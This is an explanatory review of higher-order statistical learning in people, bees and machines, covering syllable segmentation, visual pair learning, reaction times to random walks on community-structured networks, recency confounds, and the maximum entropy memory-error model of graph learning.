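# Learning higher-order statistical structure: how people and machines discover relations between relations

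## What it means to learn a relation between relations

Statistical learning means picking up regularities from exposure, without instruction or feedback. Psychologists began to study it under that name in the 1990s, with infants listening to speech, and have since found it in adults, newborns and honeybees. Most of their experiments concern simple links, such as one syllable tending to follow another or two shapes tending to appear side by side. But learners can also pick up higher-order structure, such as how a whole set of events fits together, what many links have in common, or that two pairs of things are linked in the same way. The last of these is a relation between relations, and analogies depend on it. A glove is to a hand as a sock is to a foot because the first item covers the second in both pairs.

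Researchers call all of this "higher-order" learning, and some also apply the term to even simpler kinds. Evidence for one kind is often weak evidence for another, so it helps to start with the simple links and build up.

### Which syllable follows which

Speakers do not pause between words, so an infant who hears "pretty baby" gets four syllables in a row, and no reliable feature of the sound marks the end of the first word. But the frequencies of syllable pairs offer a clue. The syllable "ty" often follows "pre" because they belong to one word, while many different syllables can follow "ty". The transition probability, the chance that a particular item comes next given the current one, therefore tends to be high within words and low across their boundaries.

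Saffran, Aslin and Newport (1996), in *Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants*, tested whether infants can use that clue. They invented four three-syllable nonsense words, including "bidaku" and "golabu", and used a speech synthesiser to play 180 words in random order, in a monotone and without a break, for two minutes. Within a word, each syllable was always followed by the same one. At the end of a word, any of the three other words could follow, each with a probability of 0.33. Then 24 eight-month-olds heard either words from the stream or the same syllables in new orders, and controlled how long each one played by looking at a blinking light. They listened to the new orders for 8.85 seconds on average and to the words for 7.97, and infants typically listen longer to what seems new to them. Another 24 infants faced a harder comparison, between words and "part-words" that joined the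 end of one word to the start of the next. They listened longer to the part-words (7.60 seconds against 6.77), even though they had heard those in the stream too.

But the words had occurred more often than the part-words, so the infants might have told them apart by frequency alone. In *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1998), Aslin, Saffran and Newport made words and part-words equally frequent, and infants still told them apart.

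It is less clear how robust this ability is. Black and Bergmann (2017), in *Quantifying infants' statistical word segmentation*, pooled the infant studies and found a small but significant effect among conceptual replications of the 1996 experiment, but no significant effect across all the studies that used transition probabilities. Modest changes to the stream can be enough to prevent infants from segmenting it. Krogh, Vlach and Johnson (2013), in *Statistical Learning Across Development*, describe an experiment in which neither 5.5-month-olds nor 8-month-olds could segment a stream that mixed two- and three-syllable words.

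### Counting pairs and predicting from them

The loophole depends on the difference between two quantities. Suppose a screen shows two shapes in quick succession, 60 times. There are four shapes (a star, a moon, a ring and a cross), and only three combinations occur, 20 times each.

| Pair | Joint probability | Chance of the second shape, given the first | Chance of the first shape, given the second |
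|---|---|---|---|
| Star, then moon | 20/60 = 0.33 | 20/20 = 1.0 | 20/40 = 0.5 |
| Ring, then cross | 20/60 = 0.33 | 20/40 = 0.5 | 20/20 = 1.0 |
| Ring, then moon | 20/60 = 0.33 | 20/40 = 0.5 | 20/40 = 0.5 |

Joint probability is the share of all observations in which a pair of items occurs. Conditional probability is the share of one item's appearances in which the other also appears, and a transition probability is the conditional probability of a later item given an earlier one. Someone who only counted pairs could not distinguish these three pairs, but someone who tracked forward conditional probabilities would be certain that a moon follows a star and would have to guess what follows a ring.

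Honeybees seem to learn by counting. *Structuring the World* (Tabas, Fiser and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments that gave bees, human infants and human adults the same displays of shapes. The bees learned how often single shapes occurred and then how often pairs did, but unlike the infants and adults, they showed no sign of learning conditional probabilities.

Researchers still disagree about exactly which statistic people track. Endress (2024), in *Transitional probabilities outweigh frequency of occurrence in statistical learning*, argues that conditional probability matters more than frequency for shapes that appear together on a screen. Nazlı and de Lange (2026), in *What type of relationship is learned during visual statistical learning?*, argue that people combine the forward and backward probabilities, roughly as the square root of their product. By that measure, star–moon and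 ring–cross both score 0.71, and ring–moon scores 0.5.

In their experiment, people judged whether two objects, shown one after the other, belonged to the same category. The order of the objects followed regularities that nobody had mentioned to them. In one kind of pair, the first object led to the second only two-thirds of the time, but the second never followed anything else. People responded 49 milliseconds faster when the expected object appeared than when an unexpected one did. In another kind, the first object always led to the second, but three other objects led to it as well, and the gain was only 28 milliseconds. If people relied on forward prediction alone, the gain would be larger for the second kind of pair.

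### Shapes in a grid

Fiser and Aslin (2001), in *Unsupervised statistical learning of higher-order spatial structures from visual scenes*, moved the question from patterns in time to patterns in space. Adults watched a series of scenes without being told what to attend to. Krogh and colleagues describe the design. The experimenters had secretly grouped twelve shapes into six pairs, and the two shapes in a pair always kept the same arrangement relative to each other. Each scene showed three of the pairs intermixed in a three-by-three or five-by-five grid, with nothing to mark where one pair stopped and another began. In the version of the task in *The specific nature of the statistical learning deficit in developmental dyslexia* (2026), participants watched 144 grids for two seconds each and then, on 36 trials, picked the more familiar of two pairs.

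Each scene contains three of the six pairs, so each pair appears in half the scenes and has a joint probability of 0.5. The conditional probability within a pair is 1.0, because neither shape appears without the other. If two shapes each appeared in half the scenes independently, they would appear together in only a quarter of them. The vision scientist Horace Barlow had proposed that recognising objects begins with noticing "suspicious coincidences" of this sort, and Fiser and Aslin took their results as support for his theory.

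The adults learned, at the same time, how often single shapes occurred, where in the grid particular shapes tended to appear, and how the two members of a pair were positioned relative to each other, wherever the pair appeared. They also found true pairs more familiar than accidental pairings that occurred equally often, which leaves conditional probability as the cue. Fiser and Aslin later reported in *Statistical learning of new visual feature combinations by infants* (2002) that infants, too, pay more attention to pairs whose members predict each other well.

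This is an early and modest use of "higher-order" in research on statistical learning. Fiser and Aslin meant anything beyond the frequency of single shapes. In a related abstract, *Statistical learning of shape-conjunctions*, they use the term for conditional probability information about pairs. By that standard, the infants studied in 1996 had already learned something higher-order. Researchers now also apply the word to three kinds of structure that statistics of adjacent pairs are not enough to capture.

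### Indirect structure in a network

A transition network is a graph whose nodes are items and whose edges are the transitions that can occur. For example, a stream might contain eight pictures in two groups, P, Q, R, S and W, X, Y, Z. Each group is a community, meaning that its members have many links to one another and few to the rest. Within the first group, every picture can follow every other, except that P and Q never follow each other. The second group has the same structure, with W and X as the exception. The only links between the groups join P to W and Q to X. Each picture therefore has exactly three possible successors, one of which follows at random.

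No statistic of adjacent pairs will reveal the two communities. All eight pictures are equally common, and every transition that can happen has a probability of one in three, forwards and backwards. The step from P to R (same community) therefore looks identical to the step from P to W (different community) for a learner who tracks only which picture follows which.

The difference appears after two steps. From P, the stream can also reach R through S, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but it cannot reach W in exactly two steps. Q never directly follows P, but it appears two steps later with probability 2/9. This is indirect structure, or how items connect through other items. To capture it, a learner must store either the layout itself or at least some trace of what tends to occur more than one step away.

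The test is to time people's responses as the stream runs. If they respond more slowly on the step from P to W than on the step from P to R, pair statistics cannot explain the difference.

### An overhypothesis across pairs

If the two shapes in each of the six pairs in the grids lie side by side, a viewer could learn six separate facts, such as that the star goes to the left of the moon. The viewer could also learn that pairs in the grids are horizontal. That is an overhypothesis, a regularity about regularities. Children learn another overhypothesis when they work out that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape.

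A learner can store a relation between relations as a single expectation about pairs, such as that they tend to be horizontal, independent of any particular shapes. To test whether someone has learned it, the experimenter replaces all the old shapes with new ones and compares how well the person learns horizontal and vertical pairs among them. Familiarity with the old pairs cannot help, because none of them remain. Tabas and colleagues report that stronger learners learn the new horizontal pairs better than the vertical ones, without being aware of the rule.

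### Same pair matches same pair

In one task, a person sees two identical apples and chooses whether they go with a card showing two identical cups or a card showing a cup and a shoe. The apples don't look like the objects on either card. The two cups are the right choice because they are the same as each other, as the apples are. If the person sees a cat and a ball instead, the cup and shoe are the right choice. Psychologists often write the rule as "AA goes with BB, and CD goes with EF".

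The learner has to work out the relation inside each pair and then treat those relations as things that can themselves match or differ. Memorizing pairs would not work, because twelve shapes make 66 pairs and 2,145 pairs of pairs, most of which nobody will ever have seen. Aslin and Saffran (2025), in *Statistical learning*, point out that even at the lower levels a learner could compute endlessly many statistics, so some prior knowledge or bias must narrow the search. The search gets harder with each level.

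A convincing test uses items the learner has never seen and cards that share no items with the sample, and it counts the earliest answers, before feedback can teach the task. Even then, a learner could match pictures by overall uniformity without representing "same". For example, two apples make a uniform picture, while a cat with a ball makes a varied one.

### Passing one test and failing another

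A person can have one of these abilities without the others because each test leaves out something that another requires. The network test never changes its pictures, so a person could learn the full layout of P to Z in a form too closely tied to those eight pictures to apply to eight new ones. Learning horizontal pairs requires no network, because there is nothing to link beyond the pair. A learner could even come to expect horizontal pairs by becoming more sensitive to things that lie side by side, without ever comparing one pair with another. The matching test keeps everything in view and may involve no learning from exposure, so an adult who finds it trivial might still miss the communities in a short stream.

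There is some evidence of such a split. The people Tabas and colleagues class as weaker learners had watched the same kind of horizontal scenes as the stronger ones, but at first they learned other arrangements of the new shapes more readily than horizontal ones. After sleep they behaved like the stronger learners. A single test on the first day would have suggested that they had learned nothing general, or had learned the opposite of the general pattern.

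What people appear to have learned also depends on how it is measured. Participants can report explicit knowledge, while implicit knowledge shows only in their behaviour. Nazlı and de Lange relied on reaction times partly because they suspect that asking people for judgements underestimates what they have learned. Matching tasks require a deliberate choice, so if someone does well on a reaction-time test and badly on a matching test, the difference may come from the type of structure or only from the type of response.

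Researchers study this kind of learning in several ways. When people respond to a sequence of items generated from a network, their response times can reveal knowledge they can't describe. But a delay at the edge of a community, a group of closely linked items, could reflect either a mental map or just a blurred memory of recent events. To find out which, modellers build learners with known rules for remembering or forecasting and check which of them produces the same delays. Replacing the items while keeping the structure shows whether the knowledge depends on the original items, and researchers can use models of overhypotheses to calculate how much evidence an ideal learner would need to learn the structure independently of them. Matching tasks work on animals as well as people, so they can show whether comparing relations depends on language. Recordings of brain activity can reveal a change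 in how someone represents two pictures before their behaviour changes.

An experimenter who trains an artificial neural network from scratch can control everything it encounters, which is impossible with people. If the network succeeds, exposure of that kind was enough. Experiments on large pretrained language models lack this control. The models' training text is full of analogies and puzzles, and a right answer may come from a near copy of the question, so invented test items matter even more for these models than for people.

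## Reaction times to sequences drawn from a network

People respond faster to events they expect, so researchers can test whether people have learned the transition network behind a stream of items by timing their responses to each item.

In earlier experiments, described in the review *Network architectures supporting learnability*, Schapiro and colleagues drew a stream of pictures from a network with three communities. Although every possible transition was equally likely, people could mark the moments when the stream moved from one community to another. But asking people to mark breaks tells them that there are breaks to find, which a reaction-time task doesn't have to mention.

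### Fifteen key combinations

Lynn, Kahn and colleagues (2020), in *Abstract representations of events arise from mental errors in learning and memory*, showed people a row of five grey squares. One or two squares turned red, and people pressed the matching key or pair of keys. The 15 possible combinations (five single keys and ten pairs) were the nodes of a transition network. The next combination appeared as soon as the person got the current one right, and a session ran for 1,500 trials. The instructions covered only the squares and the keys, with no mention of a pattern in the order.

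Every combination led to four others, each with a probability of 0.25. The experimenters used two such networks, and 72 of the 286 participants did a session on each. The modular graph has three communities of five combinations. As in the network of eight pictures, the two items at a community's borders are not linked to each other, and each is linked to a neighbouring community instead. Only three of the graph's thirty links run between communities, and a random walk crosses one of them about once in ten steps. The lattice graph is a three-by-five grid with no communities. It wraps around at the edges, so a walk that leaves on the right comes back in on the left.

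Because every direct transition is equally likely, any consistent difference in speed between steps, or between the two graphs, must come from how the items connect beyond the next step. For each kind of link, the table compares the chance of moving along it directly with the chance of arriving at the same item after two steps, to show how much of this structure there is to learn.

| Link | Chance in one step | Chance of reaching the same item in two steps |
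|---|---|---|
| Modular graph, between two inner items of a community | 0.25 | 3/16 = 0.19 |
| Modular graph, between an inner item and a border item | 0.25 | 2/16 = 0.13 |
| Modular graph, from one community to another | 0.25 | 0 |
| Lattice graph, along the side of three | 0.25 | 1/16 = 0.06 |
| Lattice graph, along the side of five | 0.25 | 0 |

The chance of reaching a linked item in two steps averages 0.13 across the links of the modular graph and 0.03 across those of the lattice. Someone whose expectations combine one-step and two-step chances would therefore expect members of the current community more strongly than the item across the border. They would also predict the next item better on the modular graph than on the lattice overall.

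### Slower at the border

People behaved this way. Lynn and colleagues set aside the first 500 trials of each session, when response times still varied widely, and all incorrect responses. They used a statistical model to remove the effects of practice, the particular keys, and how recently the same combination had appeared. On the modular graph, people responded 35 milliseconds faster to steps within a community than to steps between communities, and they made fewer mistakes. They were also 23 milliseconds faster on the modular graph as a whole than on the lattice. Because each participant had a new assignment of key combinations to nodes, awkward finger movements cannot explain either difference.

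A further experiment tested steps that the network did not allow. The 15 combinations formed a ring, and each one led to its nearest and next-nearest neighbours on either side. After 500 ordinary trials, 78 people did another 1,000 that included 50 illegal jumps. Twenty of these were short jumps, which a legal walk could have covered in two steps. The other thirty were long jumps, which would have taken three or four. People reacted 38 milliseconds more slowly to short jumps than to legal steps, and 28 milliseconds more slowly to long jumps than to short ones (p = 0.011). Someone who had only counted transitions would have found all the jumps equally surprising, since none of them had happened before.

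So people had some sense of how far apart two items were, even when one had never followed the other. *Replay in the human visual cortex during brief task pauses* (Wittkuhn, Krippner and colleagues, 2025) also reports that multistep transition probabilities influenced how people responded to a sequence of images. But the direct transitions in that task differed in probability, so the task isolates the effect of indirect links less cleanly.

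### Recency

A simpler explanation for much of this is that people respond faster to items they have seen recently. A random walk tends to stay in one community for a while, so that community's items keep coming back after short gaps. When the walk crosses a border, it lands on an item that has probably been absent for some time. Someone who was quicker with recent items would therefore slow down at the border even if they knew nothing about the network. Recency could also explain the slowdown on the ring, because a long jump usually lands on a part that the walk has not visited lately.

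Lynn and colleagues corrected for recency statistically and also compared only trials on which the combination had last appeared the same number of trials ago. The differences remained. They also tested 120 new participants with Hamiltonian walks, which visit every node exactly once. After 700 trials of ordinary random walk, these people did eight rounds, each with 85 random trials followed by 15 Hamiltonian ones. Nothing can repeat within those 15 trials, yet people were still 36 milliseconds slower when they crossed a border. The evidence for this is less solid than for the main result, and the paper gives two different significance levels for it, p = 0.010 in one place and p < 0.001 in another.

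Hamiltonian walks also have a drawback, which Benjamin, Fló and colleagues (2023) point out in *Humans parsimoniously represent auditory sequences by pruning and completing the underlying network*. Because no item can repeat, each one makes the next easier to guess, and by the end of a community only one continuation is possible. A participant could in principle do well by learning runs of items, without any sense of the wider network. But that would make the border step easy to predict, so it is hard to see how learning runs could produce a delay there.

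The statistical corrections were a bigger weakness. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, analysed 173 sessions on the modular graph, 185 on the lattice and 177 on randomly connected graphs. The first two numbers are exactly those of the 2020 study, so this is probably a reanalysis of the same data and not a replication. Kahn and colleagues compared how well several simple learners predicted people's response times, trial by trial. On all three kinds of graph, a learner that ignored the network and only tallied which combinations had appeared recently predicted response times better than the learners that tracked direct transitions or longer-range structure. Those learners included the usual corrections for recency, which evidently did not follow the real effect closely enough.

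But recency did not explain everything. The best predictions came from a learner that combined the running tally with a forecast of what tends to follow each item. Two comparisons that don't rely on such a learner also suggest that recency was not the only influence.

The first concerns what happens just after the sequence enters a new community. Someone sensitive to communities should be more surprised by the first item there than by the second. After adjusting for how long it had been since each item last appeared, Kahn and colleagues found that people responded about 3% faster to the second item (p = 0.02).

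The other comparison uses short stretches of the stream. Suppose one person sees the sequence S, A, T, S, T and another sees A, B, T, S, T. The last T comes two trials after the previous T in both cases, so recency is the same. But only the first person has already seen T follow S, with one item in between. People responded to the final T 30 milliseconds faster in sequences of the first kind.

People learn indirect links, but recency affects their response times more. The figures of 35 and 23 milliseconds come from an analysis that used the older corrections, and they may well include some leftover effect of recency.

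### From age 8 to 22

In *Developmental Change in Structure Learning Reflects a Shift From Recency-Based to Relational Prediction*, Nussenbaum, Kahn and colleagues (2026) tested 106 people aged 8 to 22 on a network with the same layout as the modular graph. Its nodes were 15 cartoon planets. A faint striped patch on each planet showed the direction of the wind, and participants had 1.25 seconds to say whether the stripes were vertical or horizontal. The direction was random, so knowing which planet came next could make the planet easier to take in but could not tell participants which key to press. In the key-combination task, someone who anticipates the next item can also get their fingers ready.

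Over 600 trials, people responded faster to planets they had seen recently. Once the analysis took this into account, they were not reliably slower on steps between communities than on steps within them (p = 0.069). However, the difference changed over the course of a block, and recency mattered more for steps between communities, so the researchers suspected a second process. They fitted the two-part learner from the 2025 study to each person's response times. The learner's tally of recent planets influenced people about equally at all ages. Its forecasts of what follows each planet had more influence in older participants, and also reached further ahead for them.

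In one test of what they had learned, the participants then watched more planets and pressed the space bar whenever they thought they had entered a new galaxy. They pressed more often at the borders between communities, and older participants did this more accurately. When analyzed separately, the children showed no sign of noticing the borders. They pressed when they saw a planet that had been absent for a while, a reasonable strategy for someone tracking only recency.

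In the last task, participants dragged all 15 planets into a map, placing planets near each other if they had appeared close together in time. The maps matched the true network slightly better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation did not improve with age, and neither part of the fitted learner predicted how good a person's map would be. Perhaps a child could make a passable map by remembering a few clusters of planets that appeared together, without predicting anything. But maps this close to chance may also be too noisy to show differences between people.

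The researchers excluded about half of the children who finished the task, mostly for slow or wrong responses to the stripes. The remaining children may have been unusually adult-like, which would make differences between ages harder to detect. The study also tested each person at only one age, so it did not measure how individuals change as they grow up.

### Familiar sounds that nobody had heard

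Benjamin and colleagues used sounds instead of pictures and did not use response times for their main test. They had 727 French-speaking adults listen to a stream of 12 tones or 12 syllables, played at about four sounds per second for a little over four minutes. The sounds formed two communities of six. In one version, nearly every sound in a community could follow every other. In two sparser versions, the experimenters removed one or two of each sound's links, so some sounds in the same community never followed one another. Listeners first pressed a key whenever they felt a natural break in the stream, and in all three versions they pressed more often after a switch between communities. Benjamin and colleagues concede that recency could explain this result, since after a switch listeners hear sounds that have been absent for a while.

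Recency is much less of a problem for the next task. Listeners heard two isolated four-sound sequences and chose the one that fitted the stream better. One of them always contained a step that they had heard within a community. The other had one of three alternatives in the middle:

- a step between communities that they had heard
- a new step between communities
- a new step within a community

By the end, listeners rejected new steps between communities in all three versions. In the sparser versions, they chose new steps within a community about as often as ones they had heard. With one link per sound removed, they found these new steps more familiar than steps between communities that they had heard. Someone who had stored only direct transitions would do the opposite, because they would recognise only the steps they had heard.

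In the version with two links removed, the same preference was only marginal (p = 0.046 before correcting for the number of comparisons). Listeners reliably rejected the steps they had heard between communities in only one of the three versions. Each person also judged only four of the new steps within a community per round, so the test could easily have missed a real difference between these and the familiar steps. The clearest evidence is therefore that listeners treated new steps differently depending on whether the steps stayed within a community.

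Syllables took longer to learn than tones. After the first round, people who had heard syllables chose almost at random, and the researchers suspect that these participants' knowledge of which syllables go together in French interfered. A follow-up that included brain recordings, *Long-Horizon Associative Learning Explains Human Sensitivity to Statistical and Network Structures* by Benjamin, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues, attributes people's sensitivity to these structures to associations that span several sounds.

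### Linking things that never appear together

In a random walk, items two links apart often appear two steps apart, so a slightly blurred memory of the last few items is enough to connect them. A harder test is whether people connect two items that are kept apart altogether but share a partner. Luo and Zhao tested this in *Statistical Learning Creates Novel Object Associations via Transitive Relations* (2018). People watched a continuous sequence that contained the pairs A–B and B–C. Afterwards they treated A and C as a pair, even though the two had never occurred together and people were not aware of the original pairs. Luo and Zhao call this a transitive inference, a term psychologists more often use for rankings, such as concluding that A outranks C because A outranks B and B outranks C. In this study, people only came to associate A with C.

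The ability seems limited to short chains of pairs. An earlier conference version of the work, *Statistical learning creates novel object associations via transitive relations* (2016), used sequences of colours. People learned the new pair when it depended on two of the original pairs, but not when it depended on three. *Retrospective linking in visual statistical learning* describes a similar failure. Participants saw the pairs A–B and C–D, and a third pair, B–C, that connected them. They recognised all three pairs, but their choices for A–D were not significantly better than chance. In a second experiment, participants instructed to learn the associations made the link easily. People could therefore reason about a chain of this length, but watching the pairs was not enough for them to connect its ends.

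Schoenlein, Mueller and Schloss (2026), in *Color-concept association formation for abstract concepts through higher-order learning*, taught people that one made-up alien species, the Filks, had Nerky tails and another, the Slubs, had Lomby tails. They then showed people pictures of Filks in warm colours and Slubs in cool ones. In their ratings, people associated Nerky tails with warm colours and Lomby tails with cool ones, though they had never seen the tails and the colours paired. It made no significant difference whether "Nerky" named a tail or a city near the aliens.

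A third experiment added another link to the chain by pairing emotions with film genres, genres with alien species, and species with colours. People associated genres with colours, a second-order relation, but showed no evidence of associating emotions with colours, a third-order relation. The researchers say that this may be a real limit or that people may need more exposure.

"Order" here counts the links in a chain, so these are all cases of indirect structure, not relations between relations. They suggest that people who only watch can connect items across one missing link but usually not two. This conflicts slightly with the ring experiment, in which people distinguished jumps of two steps from jumps of three or four. But people in the ring experiment had hundreds of trials, and a 28-millisecond delay may reflect associations too weak to affect a choice or a rating.

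### Whether anyone learns the communities

A delay at the border shows that someone expects nearby items more strongly than the item across the border, but not that they think of the nearby items as a group. One person might know only how strongly to expect each item after seeing each of the others. Another might also have sorted the items into three groups and kept track of which group the stream was in. Both would slow down at the border, and by the same amount if their expectations were equally strong.

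*The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* (Wientjes and Holroyd, 2024) compared the two accounts by fitting four models to people's response times in a preregistered analysis. One model represents the network's hierarchy explicitly. Another uses a successor representation, a running forecast of how often each item will come up, with later visits counting less. The successor representation contains only forecasts from one item to another, with no groups, and it clearly matched the response times best. This is good evidence that people do not need groups to produce these delays, but weaker evidence that they don't represent groups at all, because someone could know the groups and still press keys according to item-by-item expectations.

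Asking people about groups does not settle the question either. Nussenbaum and colleagues told their participants that the planets came from different galaxies before asking them to spot the borders, so the idea of groups came from the experimenters. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that listeners might go on to compress a stream into a short code, such as "community one, then community two", and forget the individual sounds, but they note that their own results do not show this.

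A better test would be to teach people a new fact about one item and see which other items they apply it to. The two border items of a community never follow each other, but each directly follows an item in a neighbouring community. Someone who had sorted the items into groups would extend a fact about one border item to the other, but not to the adjacent item in the neighbouring community. Someone with only item-by-item associations would probably extend it to both to some degree. Researchers cannot distinguish these two kinds of learner from response times in an ordinary stream, because the two border items never appear one after the other.

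## Models that learn a network from imperfect memory or prediction

People slow down when a stream crosses from one community to another, even though the crossing is as likely as any other step, so their expectations must differ from the true transition probabilities. Two models could explain this difference. In the maximum entropy model, people try to learn which item follows which but sometimes remember the wrong predecessor. In the successor representation, they predict further ahead than the next item. The models make very different assumptions about what the learner is doing but lead to almost the same formula.

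### Exact counting

A transition network can be written as a table, A, with a row for each current item and a column for each possible next item. The entry Aᵢⱼ is the probability that item j follows item i. The obvious way to estimate it is to keep a tally, nᵢⱼ, of how often j has followed i, and divide it by the number of times anything has followed i:

Estimate of Aᵢⱼ = nᵢⱼ / Σₖ nᵢₖ

Lynn and Bassett (2019) point out in their review, *Graph learning*, that exact counting also gives the most accurate estimate anyone could make from the observations. Its errors are unbiased, meaning that they fall evenly on either side of the true value. On the modular graph, where every transition has a probability of 0.25, someone who counted exactly might estimate one link at 0.22 and another at 0.28. Links between communities would be no more likely to be underestimated than links within them, so exact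 counting cannot produce a consistent delay at the border.

Forgetting does not explain the delay, which requires errors biased in a particular direction. Lynn and colleagues show that losing a random share of the observed transitions is like watching a shorter stream. The estimates become noisier but still scatter evenly around 0.25.

### Remembering the wrong predecessor

To count a transition, a person has to remember what came just before the current item. Lynn and colleagues suggest that people sometimes recall an item from further back. They call the size of the error Δt and its probability P(Δt). When Δt is 0, the person remembers the right item, when it is 1, they remember the item before that, and so on. Larger errors are less likely.

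Suppose a stream contains six pictures arranged as a triangular prism. The cat, dog and fox form one triangle, and the cup, jug and pan form the other. Within a triangle, every picture can follow every other. Three more links join the triangles: cat to cup, dog to jug and fox to pan. Each picture therefore has three possible successors, each with a probability of 1/3, and each triangle is a small community. (The categories only make the pictures easier to keep track of.)

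Now the stream shows the cat, then the dog, then the jug. Someone who counts exactly adds one to the tally for "dog, then jug". In the model, the learner splits that count among the earlier items according to P(Δt). If the dog gets 26% of it, the cat might get 19%, and whatever came before the cat might get 14%. The learner therefore begins to expect the jug after the cat, although the jug never directly follows the cat.

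In symbols, the learner's belief that item i came just before the current one is

B(i) = P(0)[i was 1 step back] + P(1)[i was 2 steps back] + P(2)[i was 3 steps back] + …

where each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. When item j appears, the learner adds B(i) to the tally for "i, then j", for every i. The rest of the calculation is the same as in exact counting.

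Most of the misplaced credit goes to pairs that lie near each other in the network, because the items just before the dog were probably in the dog's own community or close to it.

### Where the exponential comes from

The model still needs a specific form for P(Δt). Lynn and colleagues derive one by assuming that the brain balances accuracy against effort. For any candidate distribution Q, they define the error E(Q) as the average value of Δt. Their measure of effort is negative entropy. Entropy, S(Q), is high when the probabilities are spread out and zero when one outcome is certain, so this measure makes precise memory expensive. The total cost, called the free energy, is

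F(Q) = βE(Q) − S(Q)

The parameter β sets how much accuracy matters compared with effort. At β = 0.30, perfect recall has a free energy of 0, because both terms are zero. Recalling any of the last ten items with equal probability does better, at −0.95, because the saving in effort outweighs the errors. The lowest possible value is −1.35, which comes from an exponential distribution:

P(Δt) = (1 − e^−β) e^(−βΔt)

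This follows from setting the derivative of the cost to zero, subject to the probabilities adding up to one. The logarithm of each probability must fall by β with each extra step. The factor 1 − e^−β makes the probabilities sum to one. Among all distributions with the same average error, this one has the highest entropy, which gives the model its name.

At β = 0.30, the correct item gets 26% of the weight. Each earlier item gets 74% as much weight as the one after it, and the average error is nearly three steps.

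The free energy argument gives an exponential fall-off in memory errors because it measures error by distance in time. If it used the square of that distance, it would give a bell-shaped curve. So only experiments can show whether memory errors really fall off exponentially.

### The formula and the prism

In a long stream, the chance of getting from item i to item j in two steps is an entry of the matrix A² (A multiplied by itself). For three steps it is an entry of A³, and so on. An error of Δt links items that are Δt + 1 steps apart, so the learner's estimates, Â, settle on a weighted average of these matrices:

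Â = P(0)A + P(1)A² + P(2)A³ + …

With the exponential weights this becomes a geometric series, which has a simple sum:

Â = (1 − e^−β) A (I − e^−β A)^−1

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1, and the exponent −1 means the inverse of the matrix in brackets. The only free parameter is β.

The table applies the formula to the prism, starting from the cat.

| Next picture | Chance after one step | After two steps | After three steps | Estimate at β = 0.30 |
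|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog (same for fox) | 1/3 | 1/9 | 6/27 | 0.205 |
| Cup | 1/3 | 0 | 7/27 | 0.186 |
| Jug (same for pan) | 0 | 2/9 | 3/27 | 0.128 |
| Cat again | 0 | 1/3 | 2/27 | 0.147 |

One-step walks get 26% of the weight, two-step walks 19% and three-step walks 14%, and longer walks share the rest. After the cat, the dog and the cup are equally likely to come next, but the learner expects the dog more. Most of this difference comes from the two-step walks, because the stream can go from cat to fox to dog but cannot reach the cup from the cat in exactly two steps. The learner also expects the jug to some degree, even though it never directly follows the cat.

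The estimate in the last row is odd because the learner gives an immediate repeat of the cat a higher probability than the jug, though neither ever happens. The walks that Lynn and colleagues used contained no immediate repeats, so their data cannot show whether people share this expectation.

The community effect depends on an intermediate β. At β = 3, the learner almost always remembers the right item and estimates 0.32 for both the dog and the cup and 0.01 for the jug, which is close to the truth. At β = 0.03, memory is so poor that every estimate lies between 0.16 and 0.17, so the estimates reveal almost nothing about the network. Between these values, the estimates reflect the network's layout. The prism's triangles are weak communities, since each picture has only two links inside its own triangle and one outside. The effect is larger on the modular graph. At the best value of β, the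 learner expects steps within a community over 1.6 times as strongly as steps between communities, and expects transitions on the modular graph over 1.4 times as strongly as those on the lattice.

### Fitting the model to individuals

To predict response times from expectations, Lynn and colleagues assumed that response time falls linearly as expected probability rises. They fitted three parameters for each person (β, a baseline time and a slope) after removing the effects of practice, key combination and recency from the response times.

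The 286 participants produced 358 sequences on the modular and lattice graphs. The best fit was exact counting (β → ∞) for 40 of these and no knowledge of the structure (β → 0) for another 73. The other 245 had an average β of 0.30. So for nearly a third of the sequences, the best-fitting version of the model predicts no community effect.

The average slope was −735 milliseconds, so the gap between the dog and the cup in the prism would make people about 14 milliseconds slower to respond to the cup.

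Lynn and colleagues compared their model with learners that keep separate, accurate counts of which items appear one, two and three steps apart. The maximum entropy model predicted response times better than any of them, even though the largest of these had one more parameter. They also treat the steep slope as a sign of the model's predictive power, since the largest coefficient in the three-step model was only −135 milliseconds. This is less persuasive because the maximum entropy model's estimates fall in a narrow range, as the prism shows, and a narrower range requires a steeper slope to produce the same differences in response time. The comparison of prediction errors does not have this problem.

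Recency effects are a bigger concern. Lynn and colleagues corrected for them with the kind of method that Kahn and colleagues later found too weak, so any remaining effects could be mistaken for an intermediate β.

The results for Hamiltonian walks, in which nothing repeats, were more mixed. Of the 120 people who did them, 20 fitted exact counting, 19 showed no knowledge of the structure, and the other 81 had an average β of 0.61. At that value the previous item gets 46% of the weight, so these people seemed to remember the order more accurately. The maximum entropy model still had smaller errors than the learner that tracks only direct transitions, but the simpler learner did better on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters. Lynn and colleagues suggest that people may pay more attention to direct transitions during such walks.

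Crossings are easier to predict in these walks than in a random walk, and the border delay shrank as people did more of them (p = 0.024), as one would expect if people kept updating their estimates.

In random graphs, some items have more links than others. Across 177 people, responses were slower after an item with many links and slightly faster when the current item had many links. The maximum entropy model predicts both effects. But exact counting also predicts the slowing, since each successor is less likely when an item has more of them. The speedup could partly reflect frequency, because a random walk visits well-connected items more often.

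### Measuring memory errors directly

If people learn networks through memory errors, those errors should show up in an ordinary memory task. Lynn and colleagues gave 150 people an n-back task, in which letters appear one by one and the person indicates whether the current letter matches the one from n steps earlier. Each person saw 100 letters for each of n = 1, 2 and 3, drawn from B, D, G, T and V in upper or lower case.

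Whenever someone reported a match, the researchers measured how far that letter's last appearance was from the correct position. A correct response gave a distance of zero. If someone in the 2-back task reported a match to a letter last seen five steps earlier, the distance was three. The frequency of these distances fell roughly exponentially, out to ten steps, and gave β = 0.32, close to the average of 0.30 from response times.

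Some of that pattern could come from the letters themselves. With five letters in random order, the current letter has a one in five chance of matching the previous one, and the chance that it last appeared a given number of steps ago drops by a fifth with every step. Someone who reported matches at random in the 1-back task would therefore also produce an exponential curve, with β of about 0.22. Participants were not guessing all the time, and the measured curve is steeper. But it probably mixes slips of memory with lapses of attention, so the close match between 0.32 and 0.30 is less impressive than it looks.

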